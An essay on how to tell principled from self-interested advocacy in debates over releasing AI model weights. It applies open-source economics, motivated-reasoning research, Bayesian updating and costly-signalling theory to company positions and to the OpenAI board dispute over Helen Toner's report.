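# Telling principled openness from self-interested openness in AI release debates

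## What openness means, who gains from it, and why motives matter

Developers of AI models have to decide how much of each model to release. Some publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them run and alter the model. Others keep the weights and sell access. Governments are now interested in this choice, and most of the companies advising them stand to gain or lose from the outcome. In July 2026, while the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on downloadable Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter praising open weights, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia makes its money on chips, so it loses little if models are free. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but disputed the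 letter's claims about safety. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, accepted that some of the concern was probably genuine but was "honestly not buying" the moral language, because everyone who spoke against the ban had a business reason to do so.

This reaction is natural, but it is hard to draw conclusions from. Nvidia had reason to praise open weights whether or not Huang believed the letter, and Anthropic had reason to doubt them whether or not Amodei was worried. From the two statements alone, an outsider can learn very little about what either company believes, and nothing about which is right.

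### Grades of release

At the closed end of the scale, a developer uses a model only in-house or sells access to it through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests and receive answers). The developer can refuse a request, cut off a user or withdraw the model. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through a service run by its developer or a partner. It is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whatever else the developer withholds.

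Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sorts models by access to their training data, weights and code. An open-source release must include the weights, the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer built it, so that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system. With weights alone, users can run a model and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), but they cannot trace an answer back to its origins. The Initiative's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers added new information to Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget it, which nobody could do with weights alone.

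Few prominent releases meet the stricter standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), an advocacy document from the maker of the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe the Initiative asks for. So a company that defends "open source" in this debate is usually defending open weights, and has usually withheld the data recipe, which would help a rival rebuild the model.

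Open weights can let more researchers study a model and test it for vulnerabilities, let users run it on their own devices and keep sensitive data there, and help communities in low-resource regions benefit from AI they might otherwise not get, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Amodei agrees that open models can widen access, competition and customer control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Supporters also argue on safety grounds that closed models can be breached and misused too, and can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect", as the July letter quoted in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) puts it.

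The main argument against openness is that nobody can recall a published model. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the important break in the scale of openness between hosted access and downloadable weights. Users can also remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. Attackers may gain more than defenders. Amodei's statement for Anthropic gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with common materials, while defending against the weapon would take years.

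Much of the dispute is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that an open model adds little risk if it only matches what is cheap and available elsewhere. It also warns that a comparison on release day is not enough, because later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical wherever those protections fail. The comparison also gets harder as open models approach the most capable closed models. In September 2026, Mozilla put the lag at about four months.

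Both camps could in principle accept the tiered approach that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes, in which demonstrated safety, not ideology or precedent, decides how openly a developer may release a model. But the measurements this approach needs are scarce. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with the alternatives. When measurements are scarce, people rely on judgment, which is most easily swayed by self-interest.

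### Who gains from openness

Economists met a similar puzzle a generation ago, when companies began to pay for software that anyone could copy. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, explained much of it through complements. A complement is a product that sells better when another product is cheap. A personal computer, for example, needs both a processor and an operating system. If Linux, which is free, displaced Windows, the computer would cost less, and Intel could sell more chips at the same price, or change the price if that earned more. Either way its profit would rise, even though it had written none of the software.

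Giving away one's own product is a larger step, and Lerner and Tirole say it pays only when the release raises the firm's profit on a complement by more than the firm gives up on the product itself. This is the old strategy of giving away the razor to sell the blades, and Hewlett-Packard followed it when it released code and sold consulting around it. The temptation is strongest for a firm that is too small to compete in the main market or has fallen behind the leader, because it has almost no profit on the product to lose.

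AI companies occupy each of these positions. For a chip maker, *p* is near zero and *c* may be very large, since every free model needs hardware to run on. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big customers of Nvidia, are trying to depend on it less, so users of open models could in time become its main buyers. Cloud companies rent out the machines that free models run on. A company that makes its money from advertising can treat models as an input to get as cheaply as possible, and Mark Zuckerberg said outright in his 2024 essay in favour of open models that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A developer whose model trails the best has few sales to protect and may win users and attention by publishing it. The leading developer has a large *p* and, by this reasoning, keeps its weights private.

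Customers also gain, because they can run an open-weight model themselves or choose among hosts instead of depending on one provider's infrastructure and paying its fees. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which builds its service on other firms' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone in the field would welcome it. That pressure was real in September 2026, when, according to Mozilla, the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a general capability index and cost 60% as much.

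Individuals can gain from openness too. Lerner and Tirole argued that programmers who contribute to open projects advertise their talent, because outsiders can see who wrote what and how hard it was. The founders of Sun, Netscape and Red Hat had shown their ability in open projects before they raised money. A researcher who wants to publish models may care about science and also want a reputation that unpublished work would not build.

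These incentives are limited because a company that pays for an open model bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other seller of complements. Lerner and Tirole therefore expected such subsidies to stay small unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium. Praising openness costs much less than paying for a model, so we should expect companies that stand to gain from openness to praise it more readily than they fund it.

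### Who gains from restriction

Some people also gain from rules. When the economist Bruce Yandle went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, he expected industry to oppose costly rules, but found that some companies were afraid he would get rid of them. His explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists provide the public justification, the bootleggers make money, and the regulator is content with a law that is easy to administer. Yandle has since applied the phrase to AI regulation, in an article listed on Reason's *Bruce Yandle* page.

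Limiting open weights would protect sellers of closed models from their cheapest competition. Mandatory testing would burden a large laboratory that already tests its models less than a small one that does not, and it would bring work to testing organisations. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture" by using fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, at the expense of start-ups and open models.

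Yet the companies' positions do not fit this pattern neatly. Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, but both signed the July letter, which left Anthropic, in the words of Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), "alone in defending the business model all three companies still depend on". Forlini explains OpenAI's choice by self-interest too. The company may fear a government that dictates which models anyone can offer, and it had just had to work closely with officials before it could launch a model of its own. That may well be true, but explanations of this kind have a weakness. A large company has so many interests that a critic can find one to fit whatever it does, and an explanation that would have fitted a refusal to sign just as well does not explain why OpenAI signed.

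### Interest and belief

Advocates who gain from openness fall into at least three groups, though talk of "real reasons" tends to assume that they either believe their public argument or are lying. A cynical advocate does not believe the argument and makes it for the gain. A motivated believer is sincere, but believes it because it is convenient. An independent believer would believe it anyway. Only the independent believer's support is principled, because it would survive the loss of the gain. Support that would not survive is self-interested, whether or not the supporter knows this.

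Motivated belief is the hardest of these to detect, and probably common. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) reviewed the psychological research and distinguished accuracy goals, where people want the right answer, from directional goals, where they want a particular answer. People with a directional goal search their memories for facts and rules that favour the conclusion they want, assemble a case that might persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if the case holds up. For example, people who want to believe they will do well academically may recall past successes more readily than failures. They keep what Kunda, borrowing a phrase, calls an "illusion of objectivity", because they do not notice that wanting a different conclusion would have led them to different evidence. An executive who reasons this way would pass any test of sincerity. The executive's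 arguments might also be good, since the process depends on finding good ones.

Critics of the theory objected in the 1970s that prior beliefs could explain the same experimental results without any motive, and Kunda's account of the mechanism was partly a response to them. Verrina (2025) repeated a well-known economic experiment on self-serving beliefs with a larger sample and did not reproduce its main findings; if anything, the beliefs leaned the other way. So we can't assume that an interest has biased someone's belief just because they have that interest.

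Conviction and financial interest can also coincide for innocent reasons. People who already believe in open software start companies that give software away, then hire others who agree with them. People who fear AI go to work at laboratories that promise caution. Their conviction came first and led to the financial stake. A policy may also be good for both the public and the company that proposes it. The Baptists in Yandle's story were sincere, even though bootleggers benefited from the same laws.

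### How far interest moves positions

Medicine offers the best measurements, because most reports of clinical trials name their funders. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled papers comparing manufacturer-funded trials of drugs and medical devices with trials funded by others. The review included 75 papers, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence moderate for the first figure and low for the second. The data on harms were too sparse to support a conclusion.

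Suppose that 50 of every 100 independent trials favour the product. A ratio of 1.27 would then mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials do. That is a substantial difference, though most of those 64 would presumably have been favourable under another funder too. The reviewers found no evidence that sloppier methods explained the difference. Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks for bias, and better on blinding. But their conclusions matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83), which suggests that sponsorship partly influences how results are interpreted. Sponsors also choose what to test and what to compare it with, which may explain some of the difference.

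The effect can be larger. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by the industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 that had mixed funding or no industry funding.

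Essays on open weights have no protocol or control group, so self-interest probably biases them at least as much as it biases drug trials. This is only an analogy, but it gives reason to discount what companies with a stake in the debate say.

Observers, however, tend to discount too much for self-interest. In a 1998 study, Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner asked American undergraduates whether they would give blood, either for nothing or for $15. About 63% said they would do it for nothing and 73% for the money. The students guessed that 32% of their peers would do it for nothing and 62% for the money, so they overestimated the effect of payment about threefold. Brick, Fillon and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, ran a preregistered replication of two of the original studies with about 800 people in the United States and 799 in Britain. Participants again overestimated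 the effect of payment, by 0.59 and 0.57 standard deviations in the two samples. They also overestimated how much being a smoker affects a person's views on smoking policy, by 0.75 and 0.84. The smoking result is more relevant to AI release debates because it concerns opinions about a rule that would affect the people who hold them. But the replication measured what people said, and people may describe themselves too favorably. A smoker's stake in a smoking ban is also quite different from a chip maker's stake in the market for models.

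Observers also think worse of an act with both a charitable and a commercial motive than of a purely selfish one. *Tainted altruism* confirms this in a 501-participant replication of earlier experiments by Newman and Cain. A company that says openness is good for the world, and profits from it, should therefore expect more hostility than one that mentions only the profit, but that hostility doesn't show how sincere the company is.

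### What a motive can settle

A company's motives don't determine whether open models are safe or dangerous, even if Sacks is right that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors, and even if Nvidia only wants to sell chips. Rejecting a claim because of its source is the genetic fallacy, since someone with nothing to gain could have made the same claim. Whether a model helps people make pathogens depends on the model, so a critic who thinks Amodei's argument about biology is wrong has to find the faulty premise or inference.

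Motives do matter, though, when the audience has to rely on the speaker as well as the argument, most obviously with testimony. A developer that cites its own unpublished tests is asking readers to take its word. How much that word is worth depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if it is true than if it is false. As an invented example, say a company would call its model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were not. The ratio is about 1.2, so a reader who began at even odds should move to about 54%. An evaluator with no stake, who would call a safe model safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time, would move the same reader to 82%. Self-interest pushes the ratio towards one, at which point the statement carries no information. It does not push the ratio below one, so a self-serving statement is not evidence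 for the opposite, though cynical readers often treat it that way.

Motives also help predict conduct. We should expect a developer that publishes its weights because *c* exceeds *p* to stop when its models become good enough to sell, but we should not expect this of one that publishes from conviction. Lerner and Tirole noted that a corporation may be unable to promise credibly that its code will stay public. Netscape ran into this problem in 1998 when it opened part of its browser. Its first proposed licence would have let it take the jointly developed code back into a proprietary product. Outside programmers were suspicious, and Netscape ended up with a stricter licence. For AI, the prediction applies only to future models, because copies of weights already published stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides.

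Motives also matter when we decide whom to trust with discretion, because we can't check the decisions a company or agency will make in private next year the way we can check an argument today. A developer that judges for itself when a model is safe enough to publish has this discretion, and it can make a mistake that it can't undo. Whoever decides which models others may publish has it too. Those who block a release by mistake can still allow it later, but the delay does harm, and a competitor in the position of Yandle's bootleggers may want the block mainly for the delay.

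## Testing conduct by consistency and by cost

How a company handles its models is usually better evidence of its motives than what it says, but much of that conduct is uninformative too. A company that believes in openness would publish a model it could not have sold, but so would a company that wants attention. An act helps distinguish the two motives only if it is much more likely under one than under the other.

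Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The ratio here is the probability of the observation if the company is principled, divided by its probability if the company is self-interested. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of principle mean an 80% probability that the company is principled, and even odds mean 50%.

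### An invented example

Suppose a company publishes its models and says it does so on principle. An observer who knows nothing else about the company gives that claim a 50% chance of being true. Each row of this table starts again from that 50%, and all the figures are invented.

| Situation | What the company does | Likelihood if principled | Likelihood if interested | Ratio | Probability that it is principled |
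|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It sells no access | Publishes | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| It sells access | Keeps publishing | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| It sells access | Closes | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
| It sells access and a new danger appears | Closes | 70% | 80% | 0.88 | 47% |
| It sells access and a new danger appears | Keeps publishing | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |

While the company sells no access, it gives up very little by publishing. Almost any company in its place would publish, so a release moves the observer's estimate by one percentage point. A long record of such releases adds less than one might think, because the observer can multiply by 1.06 again for a new model only if its release was a fresh decision. If the company settled its policy once and then followed it, all its releases together count as one piece of evidence.

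Once the company sells access, every model it publishes competes with its own product. The two motives then lead to different choices, so an observer can learn a good deal from whichever one the company makes.

Then suppose a new danger appears in the same month, for example that the next model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A principled company now also has a strong reason to close. The ratio for closing goes back to about 0.9, so the observer learns almost nothing from the closing, though the company may still have closed for the money.

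Often the observer is unsure whether the danger was real. If there was an even chance that it was, a principled company would have closed with a probability of 45% (halfway between 20% and 70%) and a self-interested one with a probability of 80%. The ratio is then 0.56, and the probability that a company that closed was principled is 36%. So two people who argue about whether a company betrayed its principles may agree about how self-interested companies behave but disagree about the danger, and they could make more progress by discussing the danger.

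The result also depends on how confident someone was to begin with. Someone who was 90% confident in the company's principles would still be 69% confident after seeing it close for no apparent safety reason, while someone who began at 10% would fall to about 3%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence. Nobody can measure these likelihoods for a real company, but to use the method, people have to say how a company with the other motive would have behaved, which those who accuse a company of hypocrisy usually don't do.

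### When interest and risk come apart

To apply the consistency test, an observer looks for times when either a company's interest or the risk changed, but not both. It counts against principle if the company's position changed with its interest, and in favour if the position stayed the same when the interest changed.

Such episodes are rarer in AI than one would like, because a more capable model is worth more to sell and is also, in general, more dangerous to publish. A greedy company and a cautious one would therefore both become less open as their models improve.

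One way around this is to look at older models. Suppose a company withheld a model because of what it could do, and two years later anyone can download a rival's model that does the same. The marginal risk of publishing the old model is now small. If it still sells well and the company keeps it closed, danger is a poor explanation. Harmless but profitable products provide a similar check, since a company that withholds only what is dangerous should have no objection to publishing them. An observer can also look for outside events that change a company's interests, such as a takeover, a new investor or the loss of a large customer, because these can suddenly alter what it gains from openness without changing its models.

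In the reverse case, risk rises while the company's interest stays the same. A company that says it publishes because the benefits exceed the harms should then at least reconsider. If it carries on without any new argument, its real reason may be commercial, or it may be committed to openness whatever the consequences. Such a commitment is principled in the sense that the company would keep it even if it no longer gained from openness, but it isn't the reason the company gave.

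The same test applies to advocates of restriction. We would learn more from a closed developer's warnings about open weights if it still asked for the same limits after it began to publish its own models or depend on other people's.

A failed test also needs careful interpretation, because companies change hands and people change their minds. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that the usual models of signalling treat the sender's hidden aims, or "type", as fixed, whereas real governments replace their staff and the staff develop new aims. Companies change in the same ways, so one that said it published on principle in 2020 and stopped publishing in 2025 to increase its profits may have been sincere in 2020. Its later conduct is good evidence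 about the people in charge now but weaker evidence about their predecessors.

### Changing one's mind

Being consistent means applying the same reasons each time, so a person can consistently reach a new conclusion when the facts change. Someone who favoured open release when models could barely write a paragraph, but opposes it for models that can break into company networks, may have weighed benefits against harms in the same way both times. An advocate who never changes position, whatever the evidence, would do worse by any sensible standard.

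But a company with a new interest will also say that the facts have changed. Three checks help to tell the cases apart.

The first test is when the company first gave its reason. A company that published its worry about a particular danger before it had anything to sell did not invent the worry to protect its sales. If the worry first appeared in the announcement that closed the models, a self-interested company could have stated it as easily as a principled one, so the observer should give it almost no weight. Internal emails and minutes are valuable here when a court publishes them, because most of their writers did not expect outsiders to read them.

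The evidence should also have been new. The observer can ask what people learned between the last open release and the first closed one. A test result from that period would explain the timing. If researchers had already discussed the danger for years, it would not explain the timing, and some other event in the period might explain it better.

The company should also apply its reason to everyone it fits. If weights of a certain capability are too dangerous to publish, that holds for the company's rivals, its friends, and the company itself. Different treatment may be justified, because a rival's model may be more capable or have weaker safeguards, but the company should be able to name the difference. An observer might also check how the company treats its own past releases. A company that has come to think such models dangerous would presumably say so about the ones it has already published,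 even though that is embarrassing.

These checks work best against advocates who don't believe what they say. Motivated reasoning can pass them, because someone who looks for dangers out of self-interest may still find a real one. The advocate would then have new evidence and a good reason, and only the timing of the search would look suspicious.

### What makes a cost informative

Checking consistency can take years. An observer who cannot wait may look instead at what a company has given up. Economists developed this test for a different problem. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can tell productive applicants from less productive ones before hiring them.

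In Spence's example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. Anyone can acquire education, but an amount *y* costs a less productive worker *y* and a more productive worker only *y*/2, in effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to people with at least a certain amount, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker will not bother if the lower wage beats the higher wage minus the cost of education, so if 1 > 2 − *y\**. A more productive worker will acquire *y\** if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

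1 < *y\** < 2

Within this range, employers can identify the productive workers perfectly by their education, even if it taught them nothing useful. Everybody acquires it below the range and nobody does above it, so in either case employers can't use it to tell workers apart.

The same reasoning gives a general condition for telling principled companies from interested ones. Let *B* be what a company gains if people believe that it is principled. Call the cost of the signal *C*(principled) for one kind of company and *C*(interested) for the other. The signal separates them if

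*C*(principled) < *B* < *C*(interested)

Even a very expensive act therefore does not distinguish a principled company from a self-interested one if it costs both the same and earns both the same trust.

Publishing a model can cost a principled company less than a self-interested one, even if both lose the same sales, because the principled company also values having the model in public hands. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publishing would lose a developer $100 million in sales and earn it a reputation for principle worth $60 million. A self-interested developer keeps the model closed because the lost sales exceed the value of the reputation. A principled developer that would pay $70 million to see the model in public hands has a net cost of $30 million, which is less than the reputation is worth, so it publishes.

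Spence noticed that signalling can also be wasteful. Raising the education cutoff *y\** from 1.1 to 1.9 makes productive workers spend more on education without giving the employer any new information. Likewise, there is no reason to give a company more credit for a more expensive gesture if a smaller one would have been too expensive to fake.

Spence's model assumes that job applicants are numerous and seldom look for work, so they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signalling. This assumption fits AI badly, because the leading developers are few and deal with the same customers and officials every few months. They have a reputation to lose, which gives them another way to make a promise believable.

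### Four ways of paying

Political scientists have used Spence's idea to study how a government can make others believe its threats and promises. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes four mechanisms by whether the sender bears the cost at the time of the signal or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. The table adds release examples to Quek's scheme, and its last column gives the results of Quek's experiment on how credible people find each kind of cost.

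| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from model releases | Mean credibility, 0 to 6, when the signal costs 0, 2 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Weights that nobody can recall | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does next | A permissive licence | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does next | Continuing support for a published model | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
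| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers them by keeping its word | Safeguards funded before an open release | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Irrevocable weights are an extreme case of tied hands. A company with tied hands can usually still break its word and accept the consequences. If it promises to publish its next model and sells it instead, it loses the trust of the developers who relied on the promise. But once a model's weights are in circulation, the company cannot withdraw it. Patell and Guest call an act that removes an option altogether a "foreclosure guarantee" and regard it as a particularly strong way of tying hands, though here it covers only the model already published.

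A permissive licence is closer to a sunk cost. OpenAI chose one, Apache 2, for the open-weight models that Willison reviewed in August 2025. Under this licence, others can use the models and sell what they build with them without paying the developer. The developer gives up possible fees on the day of release and does not recover them by publishing or withholding its next model. Meta gave up less with its Llama licence because it required the largest companies to ask for permission.

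Continuing support means fixing faults, answering users and keeping the software around a model up to date. A company pays for this work over time, so it can promise support and later stop paying. Quek calls this a commitment problem and suggests that such installments may need to be backed by "tied hands", meaning a penalty for breaking the promise. A support contract would create that penalty by making the company liable if it stopped.

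A developer that promises to publish a model's weights may first have to pay for years of research into safeguards that survive fine-tuning. That research is worth most if the open release goes ahead, so the developer might recover the cost by keeping its promise. Once it has paid for the research, the promise is cheaper to keep and therefore more believable.

Real acts tend to combine several mechanisms. Quek gives the example of a nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is paid for in installments. A company that publishes its best model likewise gives up sales, which is a sunk cost. It also ties its hands and may take on years of support.

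In December 2017, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults for the experiment. They read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and how much sending the threat had cost or would cost, on a scale from 0 to 10. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. Reducible costs made the threat more credible than a costless one even when they were low. Sunk costs and tied hands did so only when the costs were high. Installment costs had only a weak effect even when high, and the difference from a costless threat was not statistically significant. Perhaps people discount costs that a sender has yet to bear.

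If observers of AI companies react in the same way, publishing a small or outdated model will persuade few of them, though threats of war between unnamed countries differ greatly from software releases. The ratings also measure whether people believed a signal, not whether they were right to. In earlier experiments with games, Quek had found that sinking costs was an informative signal, since players with more resolve were more likely to do it, but their opponents gave way just as often without the signal as with it.

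### The CSET report and the dispute at OpenAI

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied Quek's scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They defined a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. That definition fits tied hands well but sunk costs less well, because a sender bears a sunk cost whether or not it backs down. Their AI examples included public commitments to test models, spending on testing facilities, ongoing verification and investment in more interpretable models.

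One of their case studies compared two companies. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the risks it had examined before the launch. The authors thought that researchers had received the document well, but that it had been less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety because other actions had overshadowed it, most importantly the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a fairly inconspicuous research preview of technology its customers already used. But it alarmed competitors, and Google created a fast track through its internal reviews to release products sooner.

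Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product. The authors wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have provoked. They counted the revenue it might have lost as an installment cost, and said the delay had made its commitment to safety more credible.

The comparison is useful because neither example involves open weights. A company can lose money through caution as well as through openness, and observers should judge both losses in the same way. By that standard, the case for Anthropic is incomplete. The authors wrote that its motive was to promote industry norms, and that it did not expect to recover the losses through a larger market share. But the signal was supposed to establish the motive, so the motive can't also be a premise. A young company might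 delay a chatbot because the product isn't ready, or because a reputation for caution will later attract staff and business customers. The lost revenue alone doesn't settle how much the delay should change an observer's view, which also depends on how likely those explanations were at the time.

Toner had served since 2021 on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, so in the paper one of the company's own directors was praising a competitor and criticising OpenAI. Futurism, summarising a New York Times report, wrote that Sam Altman, the chief executive, reprimanded Toner in an email and said the paper put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, said in a 2025 deposition that the paper had seemed to him not far from obviously inappropriate for a board member, and that he had at one point supported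 removing Toner.

In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman instead. Staff threatened to leave in large numbers, Altman returned, and Toner resigned. In an interview covered by Fortune (2024), Toner said that after the paper appeared Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. Tasha McCauley, another former director, gave similar evidence in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman had misrepresented to a fellow director what McCauley wanted to do about Toner. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, said in 2024 that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's account of events at the company.

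Toner testified that the board dismissed Altman over a pattern of behaviour and not any one action, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial, so his dismissal should not be attributed to the paper. She also told the court that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). The CSET report described the same launch as overshadowing OpenAI's safety work.

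People can use this history for or against Toner. OpenAI's management had withheld information from her as a director, so she had some reason to think badly of the company before she wrote about it. But criticising it brought her into conflict with its chief executive, which someone looking for an easy life would have avoided. Neither point bears on the report's comparison. To find out whether Anthropic's delay was costly, we would need to know what Anthropic could have earned by launching earlier and what it gained by waiting, and Toner's seat on a rival's board doesn't affect either.

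### When a cost is an investment

Spence recognized that people may get an education for reasons other than impressing an employer, such as enjoyment or status, and said that these returns should be added to the wage. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes also present the older view that education is an investment because it makes people more productive. The fees are the same on either view, so we can't tell which is correct from the fact that someone has paid them.

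Open release has the same ambiguity. The developer in the earlier example would lose $100 million in sales by publishing a model and gain $60 million from a reputation for principle. If it also rents out computers, and the free model would bring in $80 million of extra business, the net cost of publishing falls to $20 million before counting reputation. That is less than the reputation is worth, so a self-interested developer would publish too. Observers who count only the lost sales will mistake a profitable decision for a sacrifice. A fair assessment of what a release costs therefore has to subtract the company's earnings on complements, along with any gain in recruitment or publicity.

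A company can also benefit from withholding a model. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because it could attack computer systems, and gave access to selected technology partners. Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, but it may also have strengthened its relations with the partners and advertised how capable the model was. Those benefits would have offset some of the lost sales and made the sacrifice smaller, even if the danger was real and the decision correct.

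Differences in wealth also make cost a less reliable test of motives. A large company gains more from the trust of officials and customers because it has more business that they could damage. If that trust is worth $500 million to the company, a release that costs $100 million is worth making whatever its motives. A small laboratory with real convictions may be unable to afford the same release. Ranking companies by how much they have spent on openness or safety therefore largely ranks them by size.

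Even a signal that works at first may stop working. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) argues that declarations of good intent cannot serve as signals on their own, because a signal is useful only if it reliably accompanies good behaviour. Companies can send cheap signals without changing what they do, while expensive ones may put them out of business. And once companies know which signals people reward, they have a reason to produce the signal without the behaviour. For example, if governments began to treat published weights as proof of good faith, we should expect companies to publish more models they didn't want to sell anyway.

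The hardest case is a company willing to wait. Patell and Guest argue that a state planning to exploit an overwhelming advantage in AI would gain even more from reassuring its rivals than a restrained state would, so it would accept any sunk cost that a restrained state would. A developer that trails the leaders can wait in the same way on a much smaller scale, publishing at little cost until it has a model worth selling. It will keep a promise to stay open only if breaking the promise would cost more than the model could earn.

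In principle, the developer could raise that cost. Patell and Guest suggest that a state might place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. A developer could back a promise to keep publishing in a similar way. But a deposit large enough to hold a self-interested company to that promise would also penalise a principled company that stopped because its next model was too dangerous to release.

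## Testing arguments by equal standards of evidence and by stated conditions

A company that stops publishing because it considers its next model too dangerous has to defend that judgment with evidence, and a rival that publishes a similar model has to defend its decision too. Outsiders can check, without waiting for anyone's incentives to change, whether each side demands as much proof of claims it welcomes as of claims it doesn't, and whether it has said what finding would change its conclusion.

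### The double standard

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich described the double standard as two questions. People who want a claim to be true in effect ask "Can I believe this?", and the answer is usually yes because nearly every claim has something in its favour. People who want it to be false ask "Must I believe this?", and they can usually answer no because hardly any study is beyond criticism.

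Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this on 44 students with a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. A questionnaire first classified each student as high or low in emotional lability, meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. The students then had to test a rule, for example that everyone with low lability in a certain group had died early. Four cards stood for four members of the group, and each showed either the person's lability or whether the person had died early or late, with the other fact on the back. The correct way to test this rule is to look for exceptions by turning over the cards that show low lability and late death. Only 10% of students chose the correct pair when the rule was about the other type of person, but 46% did when it implied an early death for people like themselves.

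People who dislike a claim may check it more carefully. We should expect developers of open models to find real flaws in a study of AI and bioweapons, and sellers of closed models to find them in a study of how openness helps competition. But both groups check the claims they like too little. An observer can keep the objections from both sides and ask whether each one also applies to the evidence used by the person who raised it.

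Lord, Ross and Lepper ran the classic experiment, reported in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Everyone read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared them across states. The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always had the better method. The students read the results, then the details and some criticism, and rated each study from −8 to 8.

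Supporters rated how well each study was done, giving 1.5 to the one that found deterrence and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave the same studies −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern, which Edwards (1996) calls the prior belief effect. Each group also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened its original view, by 1.5 points among supporters and 1.7 among opponents.

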